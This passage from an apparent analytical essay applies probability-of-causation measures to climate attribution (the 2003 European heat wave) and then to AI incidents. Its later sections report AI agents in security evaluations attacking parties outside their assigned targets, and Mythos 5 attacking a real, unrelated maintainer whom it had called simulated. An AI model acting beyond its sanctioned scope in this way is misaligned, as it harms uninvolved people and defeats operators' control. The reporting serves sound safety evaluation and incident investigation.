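The objection becomes stronger if the outcome is partly random. Robins and Greenland studied the probability of causation with random individual risks in 1989. Pearl handles apparent randomness by adding hidden background variables until they fully determine the outcome. Dawid and Musio object that this requires a "fantastically rich" background, which nobody could specify. Dawid suggested an alternative in 2000, in which the actual and imagined worlds share a realistic background and chance operates separately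 in each. The calculation is then the same as Galhotra and Halpern's, and it gives 0.80 in the example with 20 dangerous worlds.

*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) argues that determinism does not rescue Pearl's approach, even though computers and power grids mostly follow deterministic laws. It proves that even if the finest description of a system is deterministic, a coarser description can leave the outcome random, and there may be no real property one could add to the coarser description to make the outcome certain. The hidden variables that Pearl adds would then be mathematical devices with no counterpart in the world. The paper notes that many everyday concepts, such as "civil war" and "inflation", have no agreed translation into finer detail. "Weak oversight" is surely another, since two companies with weak oversight may have quite different arrangements, and the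 label alone leaves much about the outcome to chance.

Beckers agrees with Dawid in rejecting universal determinism and unrealistic variables, and with Pearl that counterfactuals still have definite probabilities. His proposal is equivalent to Galhotra and Halpern's, and it requires a complete model, one in which no outside cause of any variable carries further information about the outcome. He thinks this is achievable for systems that people have built, including AI systems. A language model picks its words with a deterministic pseudo-random number generator, but Beckers treats the generator as an implementation detail and the choice of words as random.

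For an AI disaster, this might give a definite PN for one link in the causal chain, such as whether an AI model would have produced a dangerous instruction without a particular change to its training. The later links involve people and institutions, which nobody built to a specification, and there is no complete model of them.

The choice between chance and determinism does not always matter. In the drug lawsuit, none of the patients who chose the drug would have died without it, so their risk without it was zero and PN is 1 whether or not chance played a part. An AI inquiry could reach an equally firm conclusion if it showed that cases like the one it was investigating had practically no risk without the factor.

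## How climate science attributes a heat wave

Climate scientists simulate an Earth without human emissions because they can't observe one. For about two decades they have compared climates with and without emissions to estimate p1 and p0 for heat waves, floods and other extremes. Carbon Brief's *The evolving science of ‘extreme weather attribution’* maps hundreds of these studies and reports that climate change made three-quarters of the extremes studied more intense or more likely. Researchers choose which events to study, so the proportion for extreme weather in general may differ. World Weather Attribution, a service started in 2015, publishes estimates within days of an event. Lawyers now use attribution studies in climate lawsuits.

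### From one hot summer to two probabilities

Researchers using the procedure that Myles Allen and his colleagues introduced in the early 2000s first choose a climate variable, such as a region's average summer temperature, and a threshold. The event occurs in any year when the variable exceeds the threshold. A study of one heat wave therefore covers all summers at least that hot, whatever weather produced them.

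They then run a climate model many times with all the known influences on the climate, including greenhouse gases, solar activity and volcanoes, and many times with the human influence removed. The weather varies from run to run, much as it varies from year to year. Hannart and colleagues point out that many existing experiments instead include only the influence under study. Such runs show what emissions would do to an otherwise undisturbed climate, but finding p0 requires simulating the actual climate with only the emissions removed.

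The obvious way to estimate p1 and p0 is to count how many runs exceed the threshold. But climate models need so much computing power that researchers typically have only 10 to 100 runs. If the event has a probability of 0.0008 per summer, there is a 92% chance that 100 simulated summers will not include a single one. Researchers therefore fit a curve to the hottest simulated summers and extend it to the threshold. The usual curve is the generalized Pareto distribution. If Z is the temperature, v the threshold that defines the event and u some lower temperature that a fair number of runs exceed, then

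P(Z > v) = P(Z > u) × (1 + γ(v − u)/σ)^(−1/γ).

σ measures how far the hot summers spread out above u, and γ measures how slowly the tail of the distribution thins out. Suppose u is 1°C above normal, 10% of simulated summers exceed it, and σ is 0.3°C. The probability of a summer more than 1.6°C above normal is then 0.8% if γ is −0.2, 1.4% if γ is close to 0, and 1.9% if γ is 0.2. A negative γ implies a maximum possible temperature, which is 2.5°C above normal when γ is −0.2.

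Researchers fit a curve to each set of runs to get p1 and p0, then use these to calculate the fraction of attributable risk (FAR). Finally, they estimate how far FAR could be off because of the limited number of runs and the model's flaws. They usually express the result in the standard vocabulary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, in which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%.

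### The European heat wave of 2003

Stott, Stone and Allen (2004), in *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, applied this procedure to the average summer temperature over a large part of continental Europe. They set the threshold at 1.6°C above normal, which the summer of 2003 exceeded and no other summer since 1851 had. They concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of such a summer, which corresponds to a FAR of at least 0.5. According to the Encyclopédie de l'environnement's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change*, they estimated that human influence had made such a heat wave 4 times as likely, with a range of 2 to 10, which gives a FAR of 0.75, with a range of 0.5 to 0.9.

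The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) described this result but maintained that nobody can attribute an individual extreme event to outside influences, only a change in the probability of such events. Hannart and colleagues disagree because, assuming monotonicity and no confounding, FAR equals the probability of necessity (PN), which is about the individual event. They argue that saying emissions did not cause a heat wave but only made such heat waves more likely can be too cautious and even wrong.

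To illustrate, they recalculated the 2003 case. Fitting the tails gave a range of 100 to 1,000 years for the average interval between such summers with emissions, and 350 to 2,500 years without. From these ranges they picked 125 and 1,250 years, so p1 = 0.008 and p0 = 0.0008. Then

PN = 1 − 0.0008/0.008 = 0.9

PS = (0.008 − 0.0008)/(1 − 0.0008) = 0.0072.

Emissions were thus very likely a necessary cause of the heat wave and almost certainly not a sufficient one.

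Hannart and colleagues say that they chose the two intervals arbitrarily, so the PN of 0.9 is best read as a worked example. These intervals make the heat wave ten times as likely with emissions as without, which is the top of the range that Stott and colleagues found. Their central estimate of four times as likely would give a PN of 0.75. Intervals of 100 years with emissions and 2,500 years without would give 0.96, while 1,000 years with and 350 years without would mean that emissions had made the heat wave less likely.

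They also argue that PN needs no separate statement of uncertainty because it is itself a probability. This seems only half right. A PN of 0.75 leaves a 25% chance that the summer of 2003 would have been as hot anyway, even if we knew p1 and p0 exactly. The range of 0.5 to 0.9 reflects our uncertainty about p1 and p0. Anyone who has to act on the result needs both the estimate and the range.

### Rare events, ordinary events and longer periods

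PN and PS differ so much in this example mostly because the event is rare. If there is no confounding and the factor never prevents the event, PS is at most p1 and PN is at most 1 − p0. A summer that comes once in 125 years even with emissions therefore has a PS of at most 0.008, and an event that would be common without emissions cannot have a high PN.

The pattern shows when we keep the warming the same and change only the threshold. In the hypothetical example below, summer temperatures follow a bell curve, and emissions shift the whole curve up by one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much summers differ from their average.

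| The summer is hotter than | Without emissions (p0) | With emissions (p1) | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations above the old average | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| 2 above | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 above | 30.9% | 69.1% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 below | 84.1% | 97.7% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 2 below | 97.7% | 99.9% | 0.02 | 0.94 |

The events in the bottom rows are so ordinary that any summer qualifies unless it is unusually cold. Hannart and colleagues say that emissions were almost certainly a sufficient cause of the summer of 2003 not being unusually cold, but almost certainly not a necessary one, because most summers are not unusually cold even without emissions.

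A rare event has a high PN only if the factor also multiplies its risk. In a bell curve, the tail thins so quickly that p1/p0 keeps growing as the threshold rises. If the tail thins more slowly, the ratio can level off or shrink.

Both probabilities can also be fairly high. The Royal Statistical Society's *Climate change attribution of extreme events and trends* relates the hottest day of each year at London's Heathrow airport to global warming. It estimates that the probability of that day exceeding 35°C was 4.5% in 1975 and 41.5% in 2025. With the climate of 1975 as the baseline, PN is 0.89 and PS is 0.39. PN is almost the same as in the 2003 example, but PS is over 50 times higher because such a day is no longer rare. These figures leave out part of the effect of emissions, since the climate of 1975 already included some human-caused warming.

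Hannart and Naveau (2017), in *Probabilities of causation of climate changes*, propose defining an event by the threshold that maximizes PNS, the probability of necessity and sufficiency. PNS is never higher than PN or PS, so a high PNS supports a claim of either necessary or sufficient causation. They use this method to assess whether emissions caused global warming. If "global warming" means any upward trend, it often happens without emissions, and PN is only moderate. If it means a trend at least as steep as the observed one, PS is low. A threshold between the two gives a PNS of 0.95. The method works less well for a heat wave in Argentina in December 2013, where the highest possible PNS was 0.35, at a threshold too low to count as a heat wave.

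That proposal is reasonable if the original question was vague, as "global warming" is. But choosing the definition that yields the strongest evidence for a cause tends to bias the result toward strong evidence, so readers should also see the results for other thresholds.

The length of the period matters as much as the threshold. Hannart and colleagues note that an insurance contract may cover only 2003, but a policymaker has no special interest in that year and may care more about whether such a heat wave happens at all. If the yearly probability is p and stays constant, the probability of at least one such summer in τ years is

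p* = 1 − (1 − p)^τ,

because (1 − p)^τ is the chance that every one of the τ years escapes. For 200 years, roughly the industrial period, the probability is 0.80 with emissions and 0.15 without. PN is then 0.81 and PS is 0.76, so emissions were probably both necessary and sufficient for at least one such heat wave. The same formula gives the figures for other periods.

| Period | At least one without emissions | At least one with emissions | PN | PS |
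|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0008 | 0.008 | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| 50 years | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| 200 years | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 years | 0.55 | 0.9997 | 0.45 | 0.999 |

Over a thousand years such a summer would probably occur even without emissions, so PN falls below one half. Anyone who calculates these probabilities for an AI disaster will also have to choose a time span.

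The 200-year figures use the same illustrative probabilities as before and assume the climate was equally warm throughout. Hannart and colleagues call this unrealistic. They expect that dropping the assumption would lower PN slightly and PS perhaps a lot, because the risk was lower in earlier years than in 2003. If the yearly risk with emissions had instead risen evenly from 0.0008 to 0.008 over the 200 years, the probability of at least one such summer would be 0.59, PN would be 0.75 and PS 0.51.

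### Why climate scientists accept the two assumptions

These simulations avoid confounding because the researchers set the emissions themselves. Nothing in the simulated climate influences how much carbon dioxide the model receives, so emissions are the only systematic difference between runs with and without them. Hannart and colleagues say the influences they study are free of confounding by construction.

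They defend monotonicity on physical grounds. For a broad class of events, they consider it unrealistic that adding emissions, with everything else unchanged, would prevent a heat wave.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because weather is chaotic. Two centuries of different emissions would presumably have led to a different sequence of hot and cool summers. Without emissions, the heat wave might have come in 2002, in which case emissions prevented it. But a failure of monotonicity can only raise PN above 1 − p0/p1, so emissions would be even more likely to have been necessary for the heat wave of 2003. If the weather in the two worlds were unrelated, Watson and Beckers's formula would give a PN of 0.9992.

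### Tails and model error

Because p1 and p0 come from the tails of fitted curves, they depend on assumptions about events that are rare even in the simulations. *On the Importance of Tail Assumptions in Climate Extreme Event Attribution* (Li and Castro-Camilo, 2025) examines this for extremes that affect several places at once, such as heavy rain across a region. In a common statistical model, the link between extremes in different places stays equally strong however extreme the weather gets. In practice the link often weakens, because the heaviest rain tends to be local.

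Li and Castro-Camilo generated artificial data with known probabilities and fitted two models to them. For an event with a true probability of 1%, the common model was typically off by 0.21 to 0.25 percentage points, while a more flexible one was off by 0.03 to 0.05. If the true risk is 2% with climate change and 1% without it (p0), FAR is 0.5. An error of 0.25 points in p0 alone would change FAR to 0.375 or 0.625. In simulated rainfall for Europe and the United States, the common model tended to inflate attribution results. Li and Castro-Camilo recommend checking which model fits the data before using its probabilities. This check helps only if the data contain enough extremes.

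Climate models also simplify the real atmosphere. With unlimited runs, researchers would know the model's p1 and p0 exactly, but the Earth's could still be different. Hannart and colleagues suggest treating the model's error as another random influence on the outcome, which widens the stated uncertainty. If a model makes hot summers twice as common as they really are, both with and without emissions, the error cancels out in p0/p1 and leaves PN unchanged, although PS roughly doubles. An error in how strongly a region warms in response to emissions does not cancel out.

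Confidence in attributing an event to climate change depends on the type of weather. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published their latest assessment, *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution*, in July 2026. It reports the highest confidence for extreme heat and cold and for other events that depend strongly on a warming atmosphere, such as large-scale heavy rain. Confidence is lowest for severe thunderstorms and tornadoes, which are too small for most global models to simulate, and for places with short or patchy records. Droughts, tropical cyclones and wildfires fall in between, according to VX News' *National Academies of Science, Engineering, and Medicine Attributes Extreme Weather*. For every type, the National Academies committee had less confidence in attributing particular events than in the general understanding of how climate change affects that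 type.

Estimates for a single event can be unstable, as a study of wildfires shows. *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (2025) used records of 17,910 days of wildfire in California between 2003 and 2020. On 380 of those days, a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres. The study trained five machine-learning models to predict such growth, then lowered each day's temperature to a pre-industrial level, adjusted the dryness of the air and vegetation to match, and kept wind and rain as they were. Across all the days, the five models gave risk ratios of 1.22 to 1.40, which correspond to a FAR of 0.18 to 0.29. But on 42% of the days with extreme growth, some models estimated that warming had raised the risk and others that it had lowered it, although they predicted fires about equally well.

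Tests on artificial data with a known FAR suggest choosing between such models by their calibration, which measures whether predicted probabilities match how often events actually happen. Calibration had a correlation of 0.87 with the error in the risk ratio, while standard scores for predictive accuracy were only weakly or moderately related to how well a model estimated FAR. The researchers recommend reporting several models and relying on totals over many events, partly because each side in a lawsuit could otherwise pick the model that suits it. This advice works well for a planner but is much less useful to someone who wants the PN for one particular fire, because the total doesn't show how much the models disagree about that fire.

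### Storylines

The methods above compare probabilities for a class of events. In storyline attribution, researchers instead take the weather pattern as given and ask how much worse warming made it. *The need for multi-method extreme event attribution* (Thompson, Ermis and Athanase, 2026) describes several ways to do this. One feeds the observed winds into a climate model twice, once for today's climate and once for a cooler one, and lets temperature and moisture adjust. Another, pseudo-global warming, re-simulates the same weather in a regional model whose surroundings have been made cooler or warmer. Forecast-based attribution lies between storylines and the probability-based approach. Researchers rerun a weather forecast that predicted the event, but with lower greenhouse gas concentrations and altered ocean, land and atmospheric conditions. If the forecast starts only a few days ahead,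 the event is almost certain to happen in either climate, and only its intensity changes. If it starts earlier, more outcomes are possible, so it can also show a change in likelihood.

Supporters of storylines object that the probability-based approach lumps together summers that were hot for different reasons. Thompson and colleagues say it therefore tends to miss real effects of climate change. It can also imply that an event that has just happened is impossible in today's climate, for example when the fitted tail has a maximum. However, a storyline with fixed winds cannot show whether the event became more likely, and it leaves out any effect of warming on how often such winds occur.

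The heat wave in western North America in June 2021, which killed about 500 people, shows how far the results can differ.

| Method | Climate used for comparison | Change in likelihood | Change in temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability-based | 1.2°C cooler | 150 times as likely | 2°C hotter |
| Forecast-based | 1.25°C cooler | 8 times as likely | 1.3°C hotter |
| Pseudo-global warming | 0.8°C cooler | not estimated | 0.8–1°C hotter |

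Risk ratios of 150 and 8 differ widely, but they correspond to a PN of 0.99 and 0.88. PN changes little once the risk ratio is large, so an inquiry into what caused this heat wave could accept either ratio, although the difference would matter to a planner who needs to know how often such heat will return. Thompson and colleagues note that the probability-based study found the event virtually impossible in a pre-industrial climate, which makes any figure for the change in likelihood doubtful. Research groups also use different climates for comparison. Some define "pre-industrial" as 1.3°C or 1.5°C cooler than today, and one uses the years 1950 to 1986.

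PN gives some support to storylines because it is conditional on what is known about the case, including the weather pattern. Storylines use the weather pattern, while the probability-based approach leaves it out. Including it makes PN depend even more on how one defines the event. The 2021 heat wave broke the Canadian temperature record by 4.6°C, and warming added between 0.8 and 2°C. With the same winds and no warming, the heat wave would probably still have broken the old record, though by less. PN is therefore close to 0 if the event is "a new record" and close to 1 if it is "a heat wave as hot as the one that occurred". This comparison is rough, because a national record comes from a single place and the estimates of warming are for a region.

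Two findings about Storm Boris, which flooded central Europe in September 2024, also seem to contradict each other. World Weather Attribution estimated that climate change had made such rainfall twice as likely and 7% heavier, but found no change in how often similar weather patterns occur. Both can be true if the patterns are as frequent as before but now bring more rain. The National Academies' *Attribution of Extreme Weather Events in the Context of Climate Change* (2016) had already warned that findings depend on how researchers phrase the question as well as on their methods.

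Thompson and colleagues recommend using several methods on the same event and stating which question each one answers. The National Academies' 2026 assessment also calls for more such studies. For lawsuits, Thompson and colleagues think probabilities alone may be enough, because how the event unfolded may not matter. According to Climate Attribution's *Extreme Event Attribution*, Elisabeth Lloyd and Theodore Shepherd argued in 2021 that storylines fit the legal idea of evidence well.

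### From weather to damage

Lawsuits and policies deal with deaths and losses, and the FAR of a heat wave is not the same as the FAR of the deaths it caused. Suppose a heat wave with a FAR of 0.9 kills 1,000 people. Multiplying 1,000 by 0.9 attributes 900 deaths to emissions. But if the same weather would have been 1.5°C cooler without warming and still killed 600 people, the storyline approach attributes 400 deaths to emissions.

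The figure of 900 is too high if milder heat waves also kill, because the multiplication assumes that a summer below the threshold does no harm. The 400 figure may be too low, because it assumes that the same weather pattern would have occurred without emissions. It would be more consistent to define the event by the damage, for example as more than 800 deaths in one summer, and estimate p1 and p0 for that. Researchers would then need to know how deaths rise with temperature, and how that rise depends on age, housing and warning systems.

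The National Academies call the attribution of such impacts an emerging field with significant potential. They ask for better models and data, especially for the Global South and for disasters in which one event sets off another. According to VX News, the Academies' committee also wants researchers to develop impact-response functions, which link a hazard such as heat to its effects. An AI inquiry would have to attribute impacts from the start, because people will define an AI disaster by its damage.

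### Checking the simulations

No observation can confirm p0 for the summer of 2003, but researchers can test the model that produces it. They can compare its simulation of the actual climate with measurements from weather stations, radar and satellites, and the same physical laws govern the simulated climate without emissions. Forecast-based attribution has the added advantage that forecasters routinely check how reliable their models are and can see at once how well they predicted the event.

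Scientists also know something about the climate without emissions. It would be cooler than today's, and the temperature records that Stott and colleagues used begin in 1851, when human influence was much smaller. The study of California's wildfires suggests that estimates are more accurate when the comparison climate is familiar. In its tests on artificial data, the typical error in the risk ratio was about 3% for a comparison with the pre-industrial climate and about 17% for a comparison with a very hot climate at the end of this century. The models had been trained on present-day data, which are much closer to the pre-industrial climate than to the very hot one.

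The National Academies have high confidence in attributing extreme heat to climate change, because the physics is well understood and the records are long. They have low confidence for thunderstorms, because global models leave out the processes that matter most. To estimate how likely an AI disaster would have been without weak oversight or an open-weights release, researchers would need some substitute for both the physics and the records.

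## Measuring risk with and without a factor: trials and repeated runs

Two kinds of experiment can provide estimates of p1 and p0 for AI. Researchers can give a model to some people, withhold it from others and compare what the two groups achieve. If the AI system acts on its own, they can run it many times, change one condition and run it many times again. In both kinds, researchers decide which cases have the factor, so confounding is not a problem within the experiment. The rates also come from observed behaviour, whereas p0 for a heat wave comes from a simulated climate. But the observed behaviour is laboratory work or an attack on a simulated network, so applying the rates to a disaster requires a further argument.

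### What people achieve with and without a model

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the help a model gives to people attempting something dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of uplift with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models of the time, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 with language models did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

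With these rates, the Tian–Pearl limits on the probability of necessity (PN) are

max(0, 0.052 − 0.066)/0.052 ≤ PN ≤ min(0.052, 0.934)/0.052,

which is 0 to 1. The four people who succeeded with a language model may all have needed it, or none of them may have. Assuming that language models never make anyone fail does not help, because 1 − p0/p1 is then −0.27, and a probability can't be negative. With only nine successes in total, chance probably explains the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

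Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without, but the tasks proved much harder. Given the internet group's success rate, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. That doubling corresponds to a fraction of attributable risk (FAR) of about 0.47, so the trial would have missed a large effect almost two times in three.

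After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks in the trial. It estimates that language models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), which gives a FAR of about 0.30 (−0.35 to 0.62). A modest benefit is plausible, since for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of participants completed the step with language models than without. If language models never hinder anyone, then even at the top of the range, 38% of the successes with a language model would have happened without one. But language models may well hinder some people, since they often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents in the DNA task. If they do, the FAR is only a lower limit on PN.

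The trial is more informative about growing cells, which 68.8% of participants managed with language models and 55.3% managed without them. Taken at face value, these rates put PN between 0.20 and 0.65. The upper limit is below 1 only because success was so common.

These figures all describe people whom the researchers assigned a language model. An actual attacker chooses whether to use one, and in that case a trial alone gives no information about the probability of necessity (PN). The trial also compared access to all the leading models with access to none, so it doesn't show what one more model adds when others are already available. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They also note that newer systems trained on biological data make far fewer errors in sequence analysis.

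### Running the same system many times

Researchers can test an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps without supervision, by running it repeatedly. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. The researchers placed OpenAI models in simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often a model attacked parties other than its assigned targets. Nobody had asked the models to do this, and they could not reach any real system. The researchers had also switched off the safeguards that normally block this behaviour. GPT-6 Astra reached the final stage of an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks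 despite being told not to* (2026).

If the factor is the choice of Astra and the baseline is Sol, then

FAR = 1 − 0.063/0.292 = 0.78

PS = (0.292 − 0.063)/(1 − 0.063) = 0.24.

With GPT-5.5 as the baseline, FAR is 1. But the two models differ in many ways, so neither figure shows which differences raise Astra's rate. A narrower factor is more informative. In ten scenarios where Astra had attacked most often in early testing, Souly and colleagues added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions. Astra acted against outsiders in 26 of 50 runs without the line and in 4 of 49 runs with it.

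| Factor | Baseline | Rate with the factor | Rate without | FAR | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.2% | 6.3% | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 | 29.2% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| No explicit limit on scope | One added line | 52% | 8% | 0.84 | 0.48 |

The last row shows that an omission by the people who wrote the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model, at least in ten scenarios picked because they provoke attacks. AISI had already used the approach more widely in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), which measured how changes to 12 features of a model's environment affect unsanctioned behaviour.

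In other tests, Astra did better than Sol. OpenAI found it significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that one simulation produced 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol. If Sol ran the same number of tasks, choosing Astra roughly halved the risk, and FAR is −1.15. Even in that simulation, Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol.

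The same factor seems to cause harmful actions in some settings and prevent them in others, so monotonicity fails for the general class of events in which an AI agent does something harmful. It might still hold for a narrower class, such as attacks on outsiders during a cybersecurity exercise. An investigator who uses test results has to choose tests that resemble the accident, and the FAR could be 0.78 or negative depending on that choice.

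### How many runs an estimate needs

Suppose that 100 control runs, without the factor, produce no disaster. The estimate of p0 is then zero, and the estimate of FAR is 1. But if the true p0 were 3%, 100 runs would still have about a 5% chance of producing no disaster, because 0.97^100 is about 0.048. The data are compatible with a p0 of up to about 3%, so if p1 is 10%, FAR could be as low as about 0.7. In general, n runs without a disaster are compatible with a p0 of up to about 3/n.

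| Control runs, none with a disaster | p0 could be as high as | FAR at least, if p1 = 10% | FAR at least, if p1 = 1% | FAR at least, if p1 = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 0.70 | no positive limit | no positive limit |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.97 | 0.70 | no positive limit |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.997 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

The table overstates the lower limit on FAR because it treats p1 as known. If the 10% comes from 10 disasters in 100 runs, the true p1 could be as low as 4.9%, which reduces the lower limit from 0.7 to about 0.4. OpenAI makes the same point in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

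In the comparison with and without the added line, FAR was 0.84. If all 99 runs were independent, its 95% range would be about 0.58 to 0.94. But AISI ran each scenario five times. If some scenarios nearly always provoke an attack and others almost never do, five runs of one scenario provide little more information than one, and the true range is wider. Some runs also ran out of budget at an early stage of an attack, so the rates are lower limits and FAR could be too high or too low. If Sol is slower than Astra, for example, a longer test would raise p0 more than p1 and lower FAR.

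This method is impractical for rare disasters. To support a FAR of at least 0.5 when p1 is one in a million, researchers would need about 6 million control runs without a disaster. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in another AISI test, a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 6 million runs would cost about a billion dollars.

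The probability of necessity (PN) is harder to estimate if the cases that actually had the factor differ from the rest, because estimating it then requires combining trial data with observations of what happened. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) works out how much of each kind of data such estimates require. Errors in PN grow as the share of cases with both the factor and the disaster shrinks, and the paper's method requires that share to stay above some positive minimum.

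In the earlier example of confounded AI deployments, incidents under weak oversight made up 5% of all deployments, p0 was also 5%, and PN was 0.8. Even if investigators knew the observed rates exactly, they would need a trial with about 29,000 deployments under strong oversight to estimate PN to within 0.05. If all the rates were a thousand times smaller, they would need about 31 million.

### Why a fresh run is not the counterfactual

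Climate scientists cannot run the summer of 2003 again, but with AI it looks possible for investigators to restart the system in the same scenario and remove the factor. Goyal and colleagues define the counterfactual of a simulated discussion as the same scenario run again with the factor switched.

However, a language model picks most of its words partly at random, and these random choices are made anew in each run. Suppose Astra has attacked an outsider, and investigators run the scenario again with Sol. If all scenarios are equally dangerous, there will be no attack in 93.7% of these runs, which suggests a PN of 0.94. But there would also be no attack in 70.8% of new runs with Astra, so most of the apparent effect of removing Astra comes from the new random choices. In the harassment example from Goyal and colleagues, new runs would likewise give a PN of 0.92 instead of 0.73 if all threads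 were alike.

The fresh-run figure is the right one if the outcome was undetermined until it happened, as in Watson and Beckers's account. Someone who wants to know about this particular run, given the chance events that occurred in it, needs a different figure.

Repeated runs can show how much of the outcome is due to chance. If Astra and Sol each attack in every run of some scenarios and in no run of the others, the scenario determines the outcome for each model. Investigators can then compare the two models scenario by scenario and count how often switching models changes the outcome. They could not do this with summers or with patients in a drug trial. Goyal and colleagues suggest that simulations can also detect failures of monotonicity by comparing effects across threads. This works for whole scenarios. If Sol's attack rate is clearly higher than Astra's in some of them, choosing Astra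 prevents attacks there. But the comparison cannot show whether a particular run by Astra avoided an attack that would have happened with Sol in the same scenario.

### Holding the random draws fixed

One way to keep the luck of the original run is to hold its random draws fixed. Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed a method for this in 2019, called a Gumbel-max model, and researchers have since applied it to language models. Suppose the system gives its possible next steps the probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. For each step i, the method draws a random number gᵢ from a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and the system takes the step with the largest value of

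log qᵢ + gᵢ.

Because the numbers gᵢ come from this distribution, the system takes each step with exactly the probability assigned to it. To find the counterfactual, investigators keep the same gᵢ, replace the probabilities with those that apply without the factor, and see which step now has the largest value. If nobody recorded the draws, investigators can sample sets of draws that would have produced the observed run. PN is the proportion of these sets for which the disaster no longer happens. This is Pearl's three-step procedure, with the random draws as the background.

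The method makes the seemingly reasonable assumption that the system switches from one step to another only if removing the factor favours the other step more. If we treat a whole run as a single choice between attacking and not attacking, several ways of linking a run by Astra to its counterfactual with Sol reproduce the observed rates of 29.2% and 6.3%.

| Link between the two runs | PN |
|---|---|
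| The same random draw, with low draws leading to an attack in both | 0.78 |
| Separate random draws | 0.94 |
| The same random draw, with low draws leading to an attack by Astra and high draws to one by Sol | 1.00 |

The Gumbel-max model gives the first row, because with only two options it amounts to monotonicity. No number of additional runs could show which row is correct. Dawid's objection therefore applies to AI systems too, even though investigators can restart them at will.

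Investigators could reuse the original random numbers, since a deterministic program generates them, but the result can then depend on irrelevant details. Software often lays the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and takes the one on which the random number falls. Suppose an agent attacks with probability 30%, asks permission with 40% and waits with 30%, and that without the factor these become 10%, 75% and 15%. If "attack" comes first on the line, it covers 0 to 0.30 with the factor and 0 to 0.10 without, so a third of the attacks would still happen and PN is 0.67. If "ask" comes first and "attack" second, "attack" covers 0.40 to 0.70 with the factor and 0.75 to 0.85 without, so the two stretches don't overlap and PN is 1. The order of the options should not affect who is to blame, which supports Beckers's view that the random number generator is a mere implementation detail.

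Real runs are harder to compare because they consist of thousands of choices. Once the counterfactual run departs from the original, the later random draws apply to different text, and it gradually becomes unclear what "the same luck" means. Comparing two models is harder still if they divide text into different units, because there is then no natural way to match their draws.

### Outcomes that are nearly certain

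How the draws are linked stops mattering if the outcome is nearly certain with the factor or nearly impossible without it. For example, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Taken at face value, these results give a p1 of 1 and a p0 of 0, so PN and PS are both 1 however the runs are linked. Because of sampling error, though, 11 successes in 11 runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 76%, and if Sol made a dozen attempts, its true rate could be as high as 22%.

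Investigators of a real incident can bring p1 close to 1 by restarting the system shortly before the harmful act. AISI did this after an incident in July 2026, when some of the seven models it was testing over 122 runs acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The model had described the people it was attacking as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked whether better information would have stopped the attack. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, so the researchers created one from just before the attack, edited it and let the model continue in a simulation.

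They first added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, so the lack of this information had a PN close to 0, at least at that late stage. When they also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. For the lack of that section, p1 is about 1 and p0 is 0.12, so the lower limit on PN, p1 − p0, and the upper limit, 1 − p0, are both 0.88. Because the limits match, the experiment gives a single value for PN without assuming monotonicity or fixing any random draws. With only 25 runs, though, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.69 to 0.97.

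Restarting a run partway through seems the most promising method for investigating an actual AI accident. Because everything before the restart is held fixed, the experiment does not test whether an instruction given at the beginning would have kept the model from ever planning an attack. It also relies on simulated responses from the outside world.

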